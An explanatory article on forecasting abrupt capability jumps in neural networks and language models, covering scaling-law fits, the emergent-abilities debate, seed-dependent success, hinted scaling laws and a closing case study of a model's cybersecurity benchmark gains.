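Sigmoid forecasts can still be accurate when they start later on the curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 134 long tasks, fitted sigmoids to the average scores of AI agents over their first 6.5 hours of work and predicted the average scores up to 12 hours to within one point. However, the best agent had already reached 48.1 points after six hours and finished at 51.3, so little of the rise was left to predict. The curves also tracked working time instead of n, and many individual tasks had long plateaus and abrupt jumps that the average smoothed out.

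### The broken neural scaling law

The most flexible of the common formulas is the broken neural scaling law of Caballero and colleagues. With a single smooth bend, or break, it is

error = a + b·n^(−c₀)·(1 + (n/n₁)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The constant a is the irreducible error, b sets the height, and c₀ is the exponent before the break. The exponent increases by c₁ at the break, n₁, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper. Each additional break adds another bracketed factor with three more constants. If the curve starts at the guessing level of one half, then c₀ = 0 and b = ½ − a. If c₁f is also 1, the curve is the sigmoid in log n.

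For a sharp break with a = 0, c₁ = 10 and f = 0.1, the error is 49.95% at half of n₁, 25% at n₁ and 0.05% at twice n₁. A forecaster would need about four million test examples to detect the gap between the error at half of n₁ and 50%. At a tenth of n₁, the gap is one part in 20 billion.

Caballero and colleagues tested how close the data must come to a break for the formula to predict what follows. They trained a small Transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples, and averaged the results over more than 1,000 seeds at each size. The break was at about 415 examples, but the formula extrapolated accurately only when the fitted points went past the break, to sizes of at least 720. The forecast therefore extended only to 1.4 times the largest fitted size.

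They then generated noise-free points from the fitted formula, to imitate an unlimited number of seeds. The fit still needed points up to 415. More runs can thus reduce the data required to points up to the break, but apparently not to points much before it. In principle, a few exact values should determine all the constants, so the early differences are presumably too small for the fitting software to use.

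In later work on a formula with several axes, Caballero and colleagues extrapolated the error on a parity task with 40 bits, four of them relevant, even though the network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Some of the fitted points still had to lie close to the break, but with several axes, such points can come from a different model size. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that a single best fit, including one from the broken law, doesn't show how uncertain these extrapolations are.

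### A worked forecast

In the Gaussian model with s = 3 and 10,000 inputs, the test error is 46.4% with one training example, 38.8% with 10, 19.4% with 100, 1.9% with 1,000 and 0.22% with 10,000. The table shows how much forecasts of the last value change as more of the earlier values become available, assuming no measurement noise.

All three formulas assume a final error of zero. The power law and the sigmoid pass through the errors at the two largest sizes available. The broken law starts at an error of one half, and its other three constants come from a least-squares fit of the log error at the three largest sizes.

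| Largest size measured | Power law | Sigmoid in log n | Broken law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 3.2% | Undetermined |
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.006% |
| True error at 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

When fitted to data up to 10 training examples, the power law's forecast is too high by a factor of 100 and the sigmoid's by a factor of 14. The sigmoid's forecast also depends on the assumed final error, since a sigmoid that levels off at 30% passes through the same two points exactly but forecasts an error of 30%. Measurement noise also affects the forecast. With a test set of 10,000 examples, the standard error here is half a percentage point, and moving the first measurement by that much in either direction changes the sigmoid's forecast from 3.2% to 2.0% or 4.7%.

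The broken law predicts well over a short distance. Fitted to the data up to 100 examples, it predicts an error of 1.5% at 1,000, close to the true 1.9%, while the power law predicts 9.7% and the sigmoid 5.2%. But its forecast at 10,000 is more than a thousand times too low. The curve through the three fitted points is still getting steeper, so the best fit pushes the break towards infinity and the predicted error keeps falling steeply. Adding the point at 1,000 moves the break to about 4,800 examples, but the forecast at 10,000 is still nearly 40 times too low.

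The power law's final forecast of 0.20% is close mostly by luck, because the true curve has an average exponent near 1 both from 100 to 1,000 examples and from 1,000 to 10,000. At 100,000 examples the same power law predicts 0.02%, while the irreducible error keeps the true value at 0.14%.

### Information from outside the curve

Because the early curve provides so little information, a forecaster needs to know more about the task. If the form of the rule is known, counting its unknowns gives a first estimate of the threshold, but this estimate can be wrong. It is far too high for the Gaussian model, and it predicted a cliff that never appeared for the ordinary network that Wang and colleagues trained on wave patterns.

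Measuring the threshold on smaller versions of the task avoids that problem, because the measurements reflect the learner's behaviour. In Ma's running-parity experiments, the Transformer's threshold grew about 2.3-fold from length 12 to length 16. The same growth from length 16 to length 20 would give a threshold of about 6,100 examples, while the measured value was about 9,300. That forecast is useful and far better than any curve fitted to a plateau could give, but it covers only one step up in length. A longer extrapolation would compound the error, and the growth could change once the network is too small or the training too short.

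All the measurements must also use the same accuracy cutoff, training budget and grid of sizes, since the critical data size in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* depends on all three. Network width may matter less. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) reports that the critical training-set size stopped depending on width once the network was wide enough. This suggests that a forecaster can sometimes use a narrower network, which needs less compute.

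A finer measure of error can detect progress that a strict score misses, such as when a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. It helps much less if the model has hardly learned anything. In the Gaussian example with 100 training examples, averaging the classifier's numerical output, signed by the correct label, reduces the required test set only from 63,000 examples to 40,000. The gain is much larger in the periodic perceptron. The formulas of Benatti and colleagues give an error of 49.87% just before the jump for a majority vote of all the students that fit the data, and about 600,000 test examples are enough to distinguish that from 50%. Such a vote would show that there is something to learn, but not where the jump will come.

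Measurements inside the network may give a better warning than the early curve. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their seeds. After 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, each one abruptly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in its input. A component that attends to the previous symbol formed about 975 steps before that, and when it formed predicted the order in which the runs succeeded almost perfectly (correlation 0.977). The small improvement in copying before the sudden rise had no relation to when the rise came (correlation −0.03).

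The warning failed when Howe changed the artificial language so that looking at the previous symbol was useful for another reason. The component then formed in all ten runs where learning to copy was impossible. These false alarms disappeared when the warning also required early signs of copying. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the warning and the rise, although the warning still came about 84% of the way through the time to success. These forecasts cover training time, for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, and a similar warning at small n would need its own test.

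Easier variants of a task can show that a method is able to learn it, and can sometimes show which versions will need more data. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, a Transformer reads a whole number and must halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. In base 6, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit. In base 8, it can also depend on the incoming carry, so a change in the last digit can affect the whole answer. From this difference, the paper correctly predicted before any training that base 6 would need fewer examples.

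It did not predict how many examples each base would need. Interpolation between the tested sizes gives a base-8 threshold about 15 times that of base 6. Bases 12 and 24 have the same simple carries as base 6 but needed four to five times as many examples.

Fine-tuning can also serve as an easier variant of a task, since training a model directly on the task can bring out an ability at a smaller scale than prompting alone. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used this shift to predict the point of emergence with as little as a quarter of the computing power that the model at that point required. The cause of the shift is still unclear. Fine-tuning might speed up the same internal change or only expose an ability the model already has. It may also work less well on tasks that combine many skills.

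## Forecasting capability jumps in language models

Nearly all the evidence on sudden jumps in language models comes from varying training compute or model size. Compute is measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. In some model families, only the size changed and every model trained on the same amount of text, while in others the data grew too. The Delphi models used in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. By the rule above, the largest has about 56 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 600 times as much data. A jump in such a series could come from the data, the model size or both, so applying these results to learning curves over n is an inference.

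### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Most of their examples come from prompting, where the model sees a few solved problems in its input and gets no further training. On simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, the accuracy of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

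A third example shows how a flat curve can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model failed Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM, a later model with the same general design and about eight times the compute, did better than guessing without the changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps come from strict scoring. The effect is the same as with the ten-digit answers discussed earlier, except that the horizontal axis is model size.

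They tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting instead of requiring a perfect answer. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models sometimes got whole answers right, at rates too low for a small test set to distinguish from zero. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

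Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under exact match or multiple-choice grade, two metrics that give no partial credit. This figure alone is weak evidence that the metrics caused the jumps, because it would also be high if the jumps were real and most tasks used those two metrics. Rescoring the same outputs gave stronger evidence. The LaMDA model family's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

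Wei and colleagues had already found something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss fell with scale even while accuracy stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. It also says a model that almost completes a task may be no more useful than one that fails completely, so the strict metric is often the one that matters.

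Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored MMLU by the probability given to the correct answer and by the Brier score. Both stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss (its average error at predicting the next token) fell below a certain value, and then improved, just as accuracy did. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the total range of scores by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the leap from 20% to 90%.

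### When the seed decides

Most studies in this dispute train one model at each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). In one experiment, small Transformers were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each size, accuracy at many sizes fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Someone who trained only one network per size could therefore see a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

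As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% rose more gradually. A genuine threshold came earlier, at three layers or two attention heads, where successful runs abruptly appeared well before most runs succeeded.

Suppose, for example, that a developer trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the chances of success are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The first success comes at the smallest size 10% of the time, at the second 27%, at the third 38% and at the fourth 23%. About a quarter of the time, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. A curve fitted to four such runs could not reliably locate the threshold, because there is no single size at which success begins.

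Zhao and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring caused the clusters. For the addition task, they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and the clusters remained.

Their experiment with real language models is more directly relevant to the amount of data. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. With 10%, one group of models stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger model did equally well with 10%.

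The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The pretraining loss showed no such split. So a roughly fourfold increase in relevant data raised the success rate steeply, from a small minority of runs to all of them. However, most of these models learned only to answer in multiple-choice format. Models scoring near zero were not producing valid answers, and few of those that did got far beyond guessing.

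More relevant data does not always guarantee success. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, but the other training sentences could favour either. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different questions. When 10% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, the models scored 0% with some random seeds and 80 to 100% with others. Even when all of them favoured the correct rule, the models learned the wrong one with some seeds.

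### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such splits in the Pythia language models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the input. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the time varied widely between seeds. In the run they plotted, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart.

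The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump but concentrated it on the few positions that mattered afterwards, a pattern described here as "sparse". To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the earlier model could already use the right information when given it. They had chosen the 16 heads that helped most, which guarantees some improvement, but not one that large.

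In a more controlled, artificial task, a small Transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 output bits, each the parity of three particular inputs. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and the step the researchers examined came when two attention heads began attending to the right inputs for one output. Biasing the attention towards the correct inputs made the network learn the task smoothly and almost immediately. The plateaus in this task therefore came from searching for the relevant inputs, not from computing the answer.

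All these results use training time as the horizontal axis, so they are not learning curves over n.

### Forecasts from fine-tuning and from loss

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, by Snell, Wallace and colleagues, was an early attempt to forecast a jump using only models that had not yet made it. They treated accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a certain value, and then as rising in a straight line. Fine-tuning shifts the start of the rise to weaker models, and the shift grew as they added examples. So they fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the shift, and extended it back to the handful of examples in a prompt.

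They could predict where the jump would start on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On two other tasks, they needed models trained with about half the compute. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true pretraining loss, which is fairly generous. In a separate forecast for a hard programming benchmark, they predicted that the jump would occur at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check that forecast, because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

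A more common approach is to fit a downstream scaling law, a formula that predicts task accuracy from pretraining loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The other 28 included some jumps, but also tasks where larger models did worse and tasks where the results were noisy or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental setup. On a test of common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices.

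Poor tuning may explain part of this irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with between 4 and 268 million parameters. They could not fit a usable scaling law, even for pretraining loss, when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models were much harder to tune. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings at each size therefore has about a 28% chance of coming close with the small model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Some of the apparent gain from scale would then come from the larger model being better tuned.

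### Hinted scaling laws

The main obstacle to forecasting a jump is that small models score almost zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Van Adrichem and colleagues get around this by giving the models help. They make a series of easier versions of a benchmark, indexed by a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
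- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing adds the token scores of a stronger "teacher" model to the model's own scores before choosing each token.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without hints. On GSM8K without hints, the Delphi models stayed close to zero up to 10^22 FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored more than 7%.

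The next step is to fit one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute (or of the number of parameters), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped logistic function. A is the upper limit of accuracy, L is the lower limit of the S-curve, and F is a floor on the predicted accuracy. Hints and compute are interchangeable in the formula, and raising H by one unit has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁).

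The table shows accuracies from a made-up law with F = L = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 6, so each additional quarter of a hint has the same effect on accuracy as multiplying compute by ten.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.09% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7% |
| 10^20 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7% | 26% |
| 10^21 | 1.7% | 7% | 26% | 61% |
| 10^22 | 7% | 26% | 61% | 88% |
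| 10^23 | 26% | 61% | 88% | 97% |

Without hints, the two smallest models would get about one and four questions right out of 1,000, too few to show much about how accuracy grows with compute. At H = 0.75 they would get about 70 and 260 right, a gap large enough to measure β₁. Comparing hint levels gives β₂, which separates the hint's effect from the model's.

The last step is to set H to zero and C to the size of the larger model. The β₂ term then disappears, and the forecast depends on β₁, β₃ and the limits. The forecast is still sensitive to errors. If the curve is correct at 10^20 FLOPs but β₁ is off by 0.1, the forecast for 10^23 FLOPs becomes 21% or 32% instead of 26%.

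Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to forecast the GSM8K accuracy of the 10^23-FLOP Delphi model from Delphi models of at most 10^20 FLOPs. Their forecast was within three percentage points of the actual accuracy, 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and using models of up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Across Delphi and four families of publicly released models, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, logit mixing reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

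That improvement is partly due to the standard law forecasting poorly when it has very little data to fit. For one model family, it predicted an accuracy close to 100% when the true value was 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two small models was off by 3 percentage points.

The method also has practical limits. Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem, and logit mixing needs a good teacher that divides text into the same tokens. For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could see the solution. The forecasts were poor when van Adrichem and colleagues used teachers from within the released families. Error was also higher with fewer seeds, averaging 3.3 points on Delphi with several seeds at most sizes and 10.2 with only one. The 10^23 model had a single seed, so nobody knows how much its accuracy would vary if it were retrained.

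The tests were also retrospective, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the S-shaped formula after looking at results from whole model families, including the large models. Their main results exclude any combination of family and benchmark where every model scored zero without hints. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but the main results therefore don't show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. Delphi was the only series in which all the models followed one training recipe. They did not try replacing compute with training-set size, which would be a natural next test for learning curves.

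### Forecasts from solutions, training runs and leaderboards

Expert solutions can also be useful without hints. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) took solutions written by stronger models and recorded how well the models under test predicted each token. They combined 10 measurements, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five, with 8 ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones. They then used some benchmarks to fit a simple ranking method, which learned which of the 80 combinations mattered, and ranked 18 models on other benchmarks. The average rank correlation with true performance was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general web text.

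Weighting and combining the measurements seems to matter a lot, since the best single measurement chosen in advance reached only 0.54. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to rank models whose scores were almost identical and near zero. They found that ranking by plain loss on the reference solutions did worse than chance on one of their two benchmarks.

A correct ranking isn't enough to predict when a model will start to succeed. Patel and colleagues predicted this by extrapolating the proxy measurements from early in a training run and converting them into accuracy. Their predictions had about half the error of existing methods over an 18-fold increase in compute.

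In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on thousands of past accuracy curves to forecast accuracy in new training runs. After seeing the first 20% of a run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks. The usual S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. But these are averages over all kinds of curves, so they don't show how well the network anticipates a sudden rise that begins after the first 20%.

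Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead used the scores of thousands of public models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the accuracy that 98% of models stay below, and called the resulting curve a capability boundary. At 10^24 FLOPs, the boundary was 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. They fitted S-curves to the scores of models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so models with the same pretraining compute were scoring higher than before.

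These checks covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show whether an existing relationship holds for newer models, not what happens at a larger scale. A forecaster can use a boundary as a sign that training methods are improving, but it has not been shown to predict a jump beyond the largest models in the data.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in cybersecurity skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared this claim with the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's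 GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

A forecaster who extended the line would therefore have expected a model this capable around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 on the wider estimate. That error is substantial for anyone planning defences, but much smaller than the errors that can occur on a plateau, where the early data show no progress at all. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

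The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so more effort could explain much of the rise. In curl, which is heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

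Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the result. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to four benchmarks, and two of them give partial credit. One counts how many of 16 steps towards full control of a program a model completes, and the other counts the steps it completes in a simulated network attack. Older benchmarks partly hid the improvement because scores on several were close to the maximum, which made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look about equally capable until harder tests appeared.

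The horizontal axis here is release date, so the seven months can't be converted into an amount of data or compute. The index also averages many separate skills, so one skill can improve abruptly while the index moves only a few months ahead of its trend. For example, Anthropic reported that earlier models could rarely develop exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, whereas Mythos Preview often could.
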